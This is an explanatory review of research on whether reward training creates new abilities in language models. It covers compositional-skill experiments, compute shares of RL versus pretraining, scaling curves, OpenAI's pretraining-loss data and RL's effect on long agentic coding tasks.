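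According to a summary of the experiments in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), RL on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them. When the training also included pairs, the model learned to handle pairs and then longer chains that it had never practised. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct attempts, did not teach the model to handle longer chains when applied to the same problems.

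The ability also transferred to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model had to know the basic steps of Countdown already, but it had not practised combining them in that game.

On single functions, the pre-RL model caught up with the RL-trained one as the number of attempts increased, just as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On chains of three or more functions, the RL-trained model stayed ahead. In a blog post, Yuan and colleagues argue that the starting model catches up only on tasks where it already does well. That seems right for the table above, where the base model could already solve two-thirds of the problems, leaving limited room for new ones.

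ProRL, a 2025 study, argued that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. When researchers start from a commercial base model, they can't rule out that its pretraining data included something similar. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small network from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything in its pretraining data.

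In this language, a letter can expand into a group of letters, and the group can contract back into the letter. If $b$ expands into $dff$, for example, then $dff$ contracts into $b$. In pretraining, the network saw long chains of randomly chosen single steps. In RL, it had to reduce a given string to a particular letter, and the reward depended only on the answer's layout and final letter. The answer could be at most 256 tokens long, which was too short to write out every step of the harder problems, so the network could solve those only with shortcuts. For example, if $ae$ contracts into $c$ and $bc$ contracts into $a$, then $bae$ can go straight to $a$, although no example in pretraining took such a shortcut.

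The two hardest groups had 16 problems each, and the pretrained network failed all 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL, the network solved such problems within 16 attempts, although its RL training had included none that hard. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check the network's shortcuts, and most were valid.

The length of training may explain some of the disagreement between studies. RL first made the network better at single steps. Shortcuts started to become common after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps after about 12,500. A shorter experiment would have shown RL only strengthening existing behaviour.

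Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then stopped, and the arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a certain move appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the weights of all the attempts that contain the move gives a total proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n},$$

which is how much more often the move appears in successes than in failures. Take eight attempts with two successes, and an invalid shortcut that appears in one success and five failures. The difference is 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the six failures and copies the successful attempt, including its invalid shortcut. In the experiment, it produced many more invalid shortcuts than RL did.

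The results still depended on pretraining. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining data, RL never reliably developed shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues then raised the overall number of contractions without putting more of them in sequence, but this did not help. RL needed a network pretrained on several contractions in a row, though never on examples that combined them into one.

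The length limit makes it less certain that these abilities were new. With more room, the pretrained network might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time, so RL may have taught it a shorter method for a kind of problem it partly understood. That method is still something new, as long multiplication is for a student who could only add repeatedly.

The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, this time on simplifying logical circuits. The model first learned from examples to remove one component at a time. It then solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within the length limit, but few of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with only 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four groups of 40, ordered by increasing difficulty. It also found a simplification that its training had never required, replacing "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" with X.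 This is valid because the part in brackets is always false.

### How repeated selection can build something new

These experiments suggest that selecting abilities and creating them are partly the same process. Each RL update strengthens something the model has just done. The next attempts then come from the changed model, which can do things that were practically out of reach before.

Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so with 1,024 attempts it has a 1% chance of finding the solution. If it also trains on easier problems that need only one or two of the steps, it will succeed often enough to learn from them. Once it gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the five-step problem in 59% of attempts. A test that compared only the first and last models would show a new ability, even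 though every update had selected among existing behaviours. Evolution produced the eye in the same way, through repeated selection, although the first cells had no eyes.

Without easier problems, the model may never get a success to build on. Solving them may still not help if the model can't do some of the steps at all.

In two experiments, RL failed to teach models to combine skills unless they had first studied examples of combinations. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) reports that models trained with RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy at predicting the result of four string functions applied in a row. A warm-up on examples of combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% with half the training tokens that RL alone had used. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five algebra problems helped only if the model had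 already studied some chains of two. Otherwise, the model learned nothing from RL, even though it could solve each part separately.

*Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. The results may differ because RL began with problems of different difficulty. Yuan and colleagues' training included pairs of functions, and a model that knows both functions will sometimes get a pair right by itself. Chains of three to five may have been too hard to solve even once.

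Results in mathematics are less encouraging than those with strings. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but seldom solved problems that combined two. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills was not enough for tasks that combined them, though training on the combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

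Even where RL teaches a model to combine skills, it doesn't teach every kind of combination equally well. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After RL, the model could build trees of shapes that did not appear in training. It learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to have trouble with deep, right-leaning ones. Pass@k would not show this difference because it counts only correct answers.

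### Predicting which outcome will occur

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that researchers must measure the base model before they can tell whether RL creates abilities. Qu proposes two measurements. The first is how often the model produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, which is closely related to the coverage principle. The second is how reliably the model carries out each step when someone else has arranged the steps.

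| Does the model solve the whole problem? | Can it do each step? | What RL should do | What to try if RL fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes | Yes | Make success more frequent, with little change at large k | More attempts |
| Hardly ever | Yes | Teach new combinations, if any attempt succeeds | Examples of combinations, easier problems or rewards for partial progress |
| Hardly ever | No | Very little | Teach the missing steps first |

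In the fourth possible case, a model solves the problem but fails the tests of its steps. Qu would then suspect the tests, since the model may have memorised the answer or found another method.

Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some of the models could do every step reliably but didn't improve during RL, because they never produced a complete solution. After they were shown a modest number of worked examples combining the steps, RL brought large gains. This agrees with *Select and Improve* and also explains how Yue and Yuan could both be right. Yue's models could already solve most of their problems, while Yuan's could do the parts but not yet combine them.

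The scheme is valuable mainly because it requires researchers to make a prediction before RL begins, which defenders of good priors have often failed to do. It will be harder to apply to real problems. A researcher can list the steps of an artificial task, but a theorem may have several proofs with different steps, and a model might find one that isn't on the list. The boundaries also depend on the budget, because a success rate of one in 100,000 can be too low for one laboratory to use but high enough for another with a larger budget.

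### Mathematics that nobody had written down

The largest AI systems have produced results that no human text contained. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be true together. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which reports that an internal Claude model found the main algorithm without human input.

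There were other such successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

These results refute the idea that a system which starts from human text can't go beyond what people know. They don't refute Yue and colleagues' claim, which was about the limits of a base model rather than of human knowledge. A base model can combine ideas in ways that nobody has written down, so someone could always argue that it would have found the 3-SAT algorithm with enough attempts. But that might take more attempts than anyone could ever make, which is the one-in-a-million problem on a much larger scale.

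It is harder to say where the ability came from. Pretraining gave these systems the mathematical literature, and reward training probably made them reliable over long arguments, where small errors multiply. Extended search after training also contributes. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) describes a research system, built on a non-public Anthropic model, that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. A system that works for days can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail, so even an unreliable model might eventually succeed.

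Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This is weak evidence for the case in the second row of Qu's table, where the parts were already familiar and the combination was new, because proofs often look simpler once somebody knows that the result is true.

No laboratory seems to have published evidence on which training stage made these results possible. A useful test would take versions of the same model from before and after reward training and give them the same open problems, search system, proof checker and amount of computation. The earlier version would need some help to use the tools at all, and that help would have to exclude reasoning copied from a reward-trained model. Only the laboratories have the models needed for this comparison.

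The best evidence so far that reward training can create abilities comes from small models and artificial tasks. In these experiments, RL produced methods that the starting model never found in a thousand attempts, but only when the model had already learned the component skills from pretraining or worked examples and could solve some easier problems. The prediction that interaction can take a model past the limits of its data therefore holds in at least some cases. The stronger claim, that reward training is what took AI past human mathematics, is plausible but untested.

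## How much of training is now reward training?

LeCun's cake is a claim about quantity, so one test of it is to measure how big the cherry has become. The answer depends on whether one counts the computation that each stage uses, the information that the model receives or the capability that it gains. R1-Zero shows how far apart these can be:

| Measure | Pretraining | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
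| Computation | About 2.66 million GPU-hours | About 101,000 GPU-hours |
| Information | About 44 trillion bits | At most 5.3 million bits |
| Score on the 2024 AIME afterwards | 15.6% | 77.9% |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. The first row comes from DeepSeek's own figures. The second row uses Ord's estimate of 3 bits of information per token of pretraining, and one bit per attempt in reward training. Reward training took about 4% as much chip time as pretraining and supplied about one eight-millionth as much information, yet the model's score was five times as high afterward.

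LeCun compared types of learning by how many bits of information they give the model, and by that measure reinforcement learning, the cherry in his 2016 cake analogy, is still a tiny part of training. Its share of computation and its contribution to capability have grown a great deal since then.

### What developers have disclosed

Few developers say how they divide their computation. The public evidence is uneven:

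| Model | Date | Reward training relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | September 2024 | Perhaps 1% | Ord's guess |
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | About 4% | GPU-hours from the developer |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Perhaps 10% | About ten times as much RL as o1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About equal | A chart in the launch video |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | 2026 | More than 100% | The developer's statement |

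OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, so the two OpenAI rows are only as reliable as Ord's starting guess. The Grok 4 chart comes from a product launch and shows just two bars. The LessWrong commentary *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts Grok 4's reward training slightly lower than the chart does, almost level with pretraining, and suggests the same may be true of GPT-5.

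Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported that it used more computation on RL for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. That is the clearest case of RL exceeding pretraining, but the ratio depends on how much pretraining the base model had. R1-Zero's RL run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which was 4% of the pretraining of its very large base model. The same number of GPU-hours could equal the entire pretraining of a smaller model.

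RL's share of training also depends on the unit, so a developer can accurately report quite different shares for the same training run. Suppose R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens each. That makes 53 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. Even after adding the work of generating the attempts, RL would account for about 0.5% of the arithmetic, compared with 4% of the chip time. Much of the difference probably arises because the model generates one token at a time in RL, which leaves much of the chip's capacity idle, while in pretraining a chip can process all the tokens of a document at once.

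Even with these caveats, reward training is clearly growing relative to pretraining. At least at one company, it went from a few percent of pretraining to rough parity in well under a year. In 2025, Dan Roberts of OpenAI showed a slide in which reward training becomes larger than pretraining. The slide described OpenAI's plans rather than measured results, though people often cite it as evidence that this has already happened.

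### Better models from the same base

Reward training could take up a large share of the computation and still improve the model very little. An ideal test of its effect would hold the base model fixed and change only the training that comes after it. The research firm SemiAnalysis has claimed that OpenAI did something like this by accident, because its flagship models shared a single base model for 18 months.

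Data released in late 2026 make the claim more believable. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He pointed out that the loss does not depend on the RL stage at all. So if two models have the same loss and different abilities, the difference must come from somewhere else. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the losses next to scores on AECI, an index of general capability:

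| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the index rose by 22 points. OpenAI improved GPT-4.5 mainly by pretraining a larger model. Its loss is clearly lower than that of any of the others, but it scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but the first two score 130 and 133, while 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model, scores 140.

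Equal loss doesn't prove that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are built on the same network, since two different networks can predict text equally well. But this hardly matters for testing LeCun's analogy. If the analogy were about capability, the stages after pretraining should have made only a small difference to what these models can do, and they made a large one.

It is harder to say how much of the 22-point gain is due to reward. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of it. But o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer, unlike GPT-4o. Ord has argued that when a base model becomes a reasoning model, most of the improvement comes from longer reasoning (about 30 times as long in his example), and a smaller part from better answers at a given length. The gain is still a result of RL, since the base model could not have made good use of the extra tokens,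 but the developer has to pay for the longer reasoning every time somebody asks a question.

The other confound is that developers change more than the reward between models. They also add mid-training, better worked examples and outputs from other models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared reasoning models with public weights, because anyone can measure how well their base models predict text. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was the same whether he measured prediction on code, web text or a mixture. So about half of the progress in these models would have happened with no improvement in prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' closed models. The 52% is also an upper limit on RL's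 contribution, because it includes everything else developers do after pretraining.

None of these comparisons can divide a model's ability into a part from prediction and a part from reward. The later stages added 22 points to one particular base model. With the same later training, GPT-3.5's base model might have gained much less and GPT-4.5's much more. Learning how the stages interact requires trying many combinations of pretraining and later training, which is affordable only with small models.

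### Curves with a ceiling

How much more a developer can get from reward training depends on how its results grow with computation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that accuracy during RL follows an S-shaped curve. It can be written as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $C$ is the RL computation so far, $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start, $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

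The ceiling depends on the recipe (the choice of algorithm and settings). Suppose two recipes start from the same model at 20% accuracy, with $B = 1$. One has a ceiling of 60% and takes 10,000 GPU-hours to reach its midpoint, while the other has a ceiling of 70% and takes 20,000.

| RL computation (GPU-hours) | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 47% | 45% |
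| 100,000 | 56% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 69% |

A team that compared the recipes after a short trial would pick the wrong one, and further training would not fix the mistake. Khatri and colleagues used such curves to predict how runs of around 100,000 GPU-hours, about the size of R1-Zero's, would turn out. They found that changing the loss function and using more precise arithmetic in the network's output layer raised the ceiling. Other changes, such as the choice of training problems, mostly affected how quickly a model approached it.

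No model can score above 100%, so some ceiling is unavoidable. A curve that flattens on one set of problems therefore doesn't show that reward training can't improve the model further, and scores on a harder set would follow a different curve. A training recipe can also level off well below 100%, after which more reward training doesn't help, and this supports the case for pretraining. But researchers can raise that ceiling without changing the base model, which weakens that case.

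### A million times more

Ord's estimate of how much computation further RL would need is the best-known argument that RL training can't keep growing. He began with OpenAI's two charts for o1, one for computation used in RL and one for computation used to think while answering. Multiplying the thinking time by 100 raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying the RL by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. A later chart for o3 is fairly consistent with this, since a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

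He then converted this into pretraining:

1. Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining as the last.
2. Two earlier estimates put the same improvement at about 1,000 times as much thinking time.
3. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking time, which makes 1,000,000 times as much RL.

Until 2025, scaling up RL was still cheap because it started from almost nothing. If o1's reward training added 1% to the cost of its pretraining and o3's added 10%, the tenfold increase raised the total cost by only 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A million-fold increase from the level of Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, would take a million data centres of that size and several years of the world's electricity. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump from cheap RL and none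 after that. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes a compatible point about the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If part of the recent acceleration came from RL catching up with pretraining, that can happen only once, and it would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

Epoch AI seems right to call the data thin. Even the first step of Ord's argument, which is the best supported, rests on one mathematics exam and a few charts that a single company published without numbers. Ord then converts to pretraining by multiplying three rough ratios. If RL needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as thinking time, rather than twice as many, the answer would be about 30,000 instead of a million.

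The estimate also assumes fixed methods, but Khatri and colleagues found that better recipes move the whole curve. Progress after October 2025 does not settle the matter. On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's best score rose from 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 155 that December, with GPT-5.2 Pro. That is a quick rise for a company whose pretraining loss had barely moved. But "Pro" versions also spend more computation on each answer, and Ord expected the remaining gains to come from that extra computation.

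### Dividing one budget

Even if reward training is inefficient, it doesn't follow that developers should do little of it. Suppose that every tenfold increase in pretraining adds $a$ points to a model's score and every tenfold increase in RL adds $g$ points. A developer with a fixed total budget gets the highest score by spending the share

$$\frac{g}{a+g}$$

on RL, because at that split an extra chip-hour is worth the same in both stages. On Ord's figures, a factor of 100 in pretraining is worth a factor of 1,000,000 in RL, so a tenfold increase in pretraining does three times as much as a tenfold increase in RL. Taking $a = 3$ and $g = 1$ gives a share of 25%. So even the estimate that makes RL look hopeless would justify spending a quarter of the budget on it. That is a good deal more than o1 received and rather less than Grok 4 did.

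The formula assumes that the two stages simply add up, which the last two sections give reason to doubt. Shen and colleagues used their chess models to find out how they combine. They ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, and fitted one equation to the results:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

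Here $R$ is the share of puzzles the model solves on the first attempt, $N$ is its number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computation spent on RL. The first term depends only on the pretraining loss $L_{\text{pt}}$ and gives the score after a fixed reference amount of RL, $C_{\text{ref}} = 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The second term adjusts the score for more or less RL than that. If a model would score 40% at the reference amount and its slope $g$ is 6 points, it scores 34% with a tenth of the RL.

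Pretraining enters the equation twice, through the loss and through the slope $g$. The slope depended more on the amount of data than on the size of the model. Part of what RL adds is there only because of pretraining, so there is no good answer to what fraction of a model's skill came from each stage.

The team used the fitted equation to score training plans without running them. They considered 13 model sizes and 260 total budgets, and for each pair they compared 400 ways of dividing the budget. The best share for RL grew with the budget. It was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model did.

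The figures are close to the 25% from Ord's estimates, but two rough calculations can agree by luck, and there are several reasons not to apply the chess result to commercial models:

- The largest budget in the search was $10^{21}$ operations. A leading language model can take around $10^{26}$, or 100,000 times as much, and the best share was still rising at the top of the range.
- The equation is a straight-line approximation to the middle of an S-shaped curve like that of Khatri and colleagues. It breaks down when models get close to solving everything, and the team saw this happen on easy puzzles.
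- A chess puzzle has one best move at each step, and a program can check every move exactly. The models used a vocabulary of 81 tokens and learned from a huge supply of human games of exactly the kind they needed. For most work that people want done, good examples are scarcer and checking is harder.
- The budget counts arithmetic operations. RL uses chips less efficiently, so the same split would look different in hours or dollars.

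The language model that the team trained on mathematics came in only one size, so it couldn't provide a best split for text.

The best split also depends on how many attempts the model gets. These shares are for solving a puzzle at the first attempt. With 16 attempts, RL hardly helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, and more pretraining was often the better use of the money. A company whose customers want one reliable answer should therefore spend a larger share on RL than a laboratory that can generate thousands of proofs and check them all with a program.

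### Pretraining speeds up again

By 2025 many people in the field believed that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the first detailed evidence on this from inside a leading company. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of OpenAI's base models. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

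According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 one of about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, this is equivalent to going from 2.7 equally likely choices for each token to 2.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was hardly better on this measure. It concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 the exception. The loss started to drop quickly only with GPT-5.3, in February 2026.

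Cotra and Denain, who work at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki writes in his post that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative abilities should appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one. Raschka (2026) takes the chart as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

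The flat stretch is less certain than it looks. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that, and a fall from above 0.9 to 0.76 does seem too large for measurement alone to explain. But one company's code is a narrow test of how well a model predicts text in general.

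Pachocki concludes from the record that the many methods behind modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. LeCun could have written the same in 2016. The view is striking from the company that did most to make reward training important, and some of his own figures count against it. For almost three years, OpenAI's models improved enormously while their predictions did not. "Harnessing" can describe this only if it includes teaching a model to win mathematics prizes that its base model could not have come near winning in a single attempt. The figures since February 2026 support his view better, because the breakthroughs in mathematics arrived together with much better prediction. This weakens any account that gives all the credit to reward.

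Pachocki wanted AI companies to control the pace of development by agreeing on limits to pretraining loss. Anthropic replied, in oaoage's summary, that such a limit would not cover whatever RL adds and would push companies towards more RL, which might be more dangerous. On Ivanov's figures, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Everyone in this exchange treats reward training as something a regulator would need to consider.

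### Anthropic's figure for Claude

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, and some much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) links to his posts and notes his clarification that the figure includes RL. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

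The figure is a limit on the total, and we can't tell from it how Anthropic divides that total between pretraining and reward training. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a network that uses 200 billion parameters for each token and is trained on 50 trillion tokens needs $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That would leave at most $4 \times 10^{25}$ for reward training, or two-thirds of the pretraining amount. With half as many tokens, pretraining would need $3 \times 10^{25}$, and reward training could take more than twice that. Both splits are consistent with what McCandlish said.

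Ord expected that once RL used as much compute as pretraining, further progress through RL would multiply the total compute needed. But most of Anthropic's models in 2026 improved while their total training compute stayed under $10^{26}$ FLOPs. McCandlish said that many of the recent gains came from better algorithms and not only from more computation, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Ord's curves may well be right about what happens when a developer adds compute without changing its algorithms. Neither Ord nor McCandlish said which stage of training the better algorithms belong to.

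## Which stage makes models pursue goals over long tasks?

Most of the evidence on reward training so far comes from problems with a single answer. A model that does well in a mathematics competition might still be unable to keep working on a software project for an afternoon, which requires it to act, look at the result and decide what to do next hundreds of times. In 2023, programmers tried to get language models to do this kind of work, using models that had been trained with little or no reward for results.

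### GPT-4 in a loop

In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and some tools. At each turn, the program prompted the model for a plan and a command, such as a web search, then carried out the command and added the result to the next prompt. BabyAGI, a similar program by the investor Yohei Nakajima, kept a list of tasks that the model extended and reordered. Neither program trained the model. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on text and then on human ratings of its replies, and has never described rewarding it for finishing long tasks.

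These agents could look things up, save notes and write short programs. On longer tasks, they often repeated the same search, forgot what they had already done or announced success too early. On WebArena, a 2023 set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed 14%, compared with 78% for people. The same year, ARC Evals (later METR) tested four agents on 12 realistic tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest.

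This counts against the idea that scaling up text prediction would produce agency with little reward training. But the agents had other limitations. The standard GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so it lost the beginning of a long task. Later models had longer context windows, better pretraining and better software around them, as well as more RL, so we can't tell from the improvement since 2023 which change was responsible.

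### The same model before and after

Researchers can get closer to an answer by taking one model and adding only RL. *SWE-Universe* (2026) did this with software repair tasks, allowing up to 200 turns per attempt and rewarding only attempts that passed. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 15,000 synthetic command-line tasks kept separate from the test. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks written by experts.

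| Model | Practice tasks | Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Software repair | SWE-Bench Multilingual | About 32% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 15,000 command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1,700 programming and command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | The same | SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
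| Kimi K2.7 Code | The same | DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | The same | SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Models must fix real software in the SWE-Bench tests and carry out command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. In DeepSWE they must add new features, and in SWE-Marathon they must build complete systems that might take an expert up to 400 hours.

Some of these gains are less solid than they look. The 42.0% is the highest point of a training curve, and the rise on SWE-Marathon is from one task out of 20 to five. Mehta and his co-authors work for Surge AI, which made the training tasks and has an interest in showing that they work. Still, Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six tests they ran, and the pooled result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

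The training was also short, with 108 rounds of 128 attempts, or about 14,000 attempts compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million. So little practice could hardly have taught the model to program, and its failures before RL suggest that it already knew how. On DeepSWE, the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. After RL, it put them in the right place and passed every test.

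Mehta and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model a way of finishing work. The trained model more often checked the whole specification, protected features that already worked and made its own tests. For example, when it had to write a file decompressor with no existing tool to check it against, it first wrote a compressor so that it could compress some data and see whether the decompressor recovered the original.

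In these studies, "base model" usually means the model before the latest round of RL. Kimi K2.7 Code could already work as an agent, and its developer had probably already trained it with a good deal of RL. The comparisons therefore show that more RL improves a capable agent, but they provide much less evidence about what a model could do straight after pretraining.

RL doesn't always help, either. Yang and colleagues first trained their model to imitate worked examples, which raised its score from 43.8% to 49.4%. Their first attempt at RL, which rewarded only complete success, never beat that score. They reached 64.0% by rewarding each attempt for the number of checks it passed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes RL failing completely when a 14-billion-parameter model practised on about 280 software repairs with a pass-or-fail reward.

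However, a pass-or-fail reward can work. *SWE-Universe* used one after removing tasks that were too hard or too easy for its starting model. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) rewarded only outcomes and trained useful command-line agents with as few as two billion parameters. Whether such a reward works probably depends on how often the model succeeds at the start, which also limits reward training in mathematics. Partial credit helps because it can rank eight failed attempts by how close they came to succeeding.

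### What many turns of practice teach

Small chances of error add up over a long task, as in the example of the 20 choices. Yann Dubois, who co-leads OpenAI's Post-training Frontiers team, says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that his team tries to lower the chance of error at each step.

An agent can also notice its mistakes and repair them. Suppose it makes a mistake at each step with probability $s$ and repairs a mistake with probability $r$. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability

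$$\big(1 - s(1-r)\big)^n.$$

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and any mistake it doesn't repair makes it fail. If it repairs none of its mistakes, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. If it repairs 80% of them, it succeeds 37% of the time, and if it repairs 95%, it succeeds 78% of the time. An agent could therefore become far better at long tasks by repairing more of its mistakes, even if it makes them just as often.

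In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something like this in a small model, Qwen3-4B. They put the versions from before and after RL in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each. In a programming task, they scored each action by how many tests the code passed. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole, they could calculate the exact value of every move.

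| Measure | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success when continuing from a mistake, before RL | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success when continuing from a mistake, after RL | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Overall, the trained model's single actions were slightly worse than those of the model it had started from, but it did better late in long attempts and after mistakes that the researchers inserted on purpose. The part of general agency that reward training improved here was therefore the ability to adjust to what happens along the way.

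The trained model needed enough turns to use this ability, and when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few, its lead over the starting model shrank. On some tasks it did worse. This fits the calculation, since repairs take extra turns. The team got steadier results by varying the number of turns during training. Relying on repairs also means that an agent with a high success rate can still be risky, because some mistakes, such as deleting a customer's database, may be impossible to undo.

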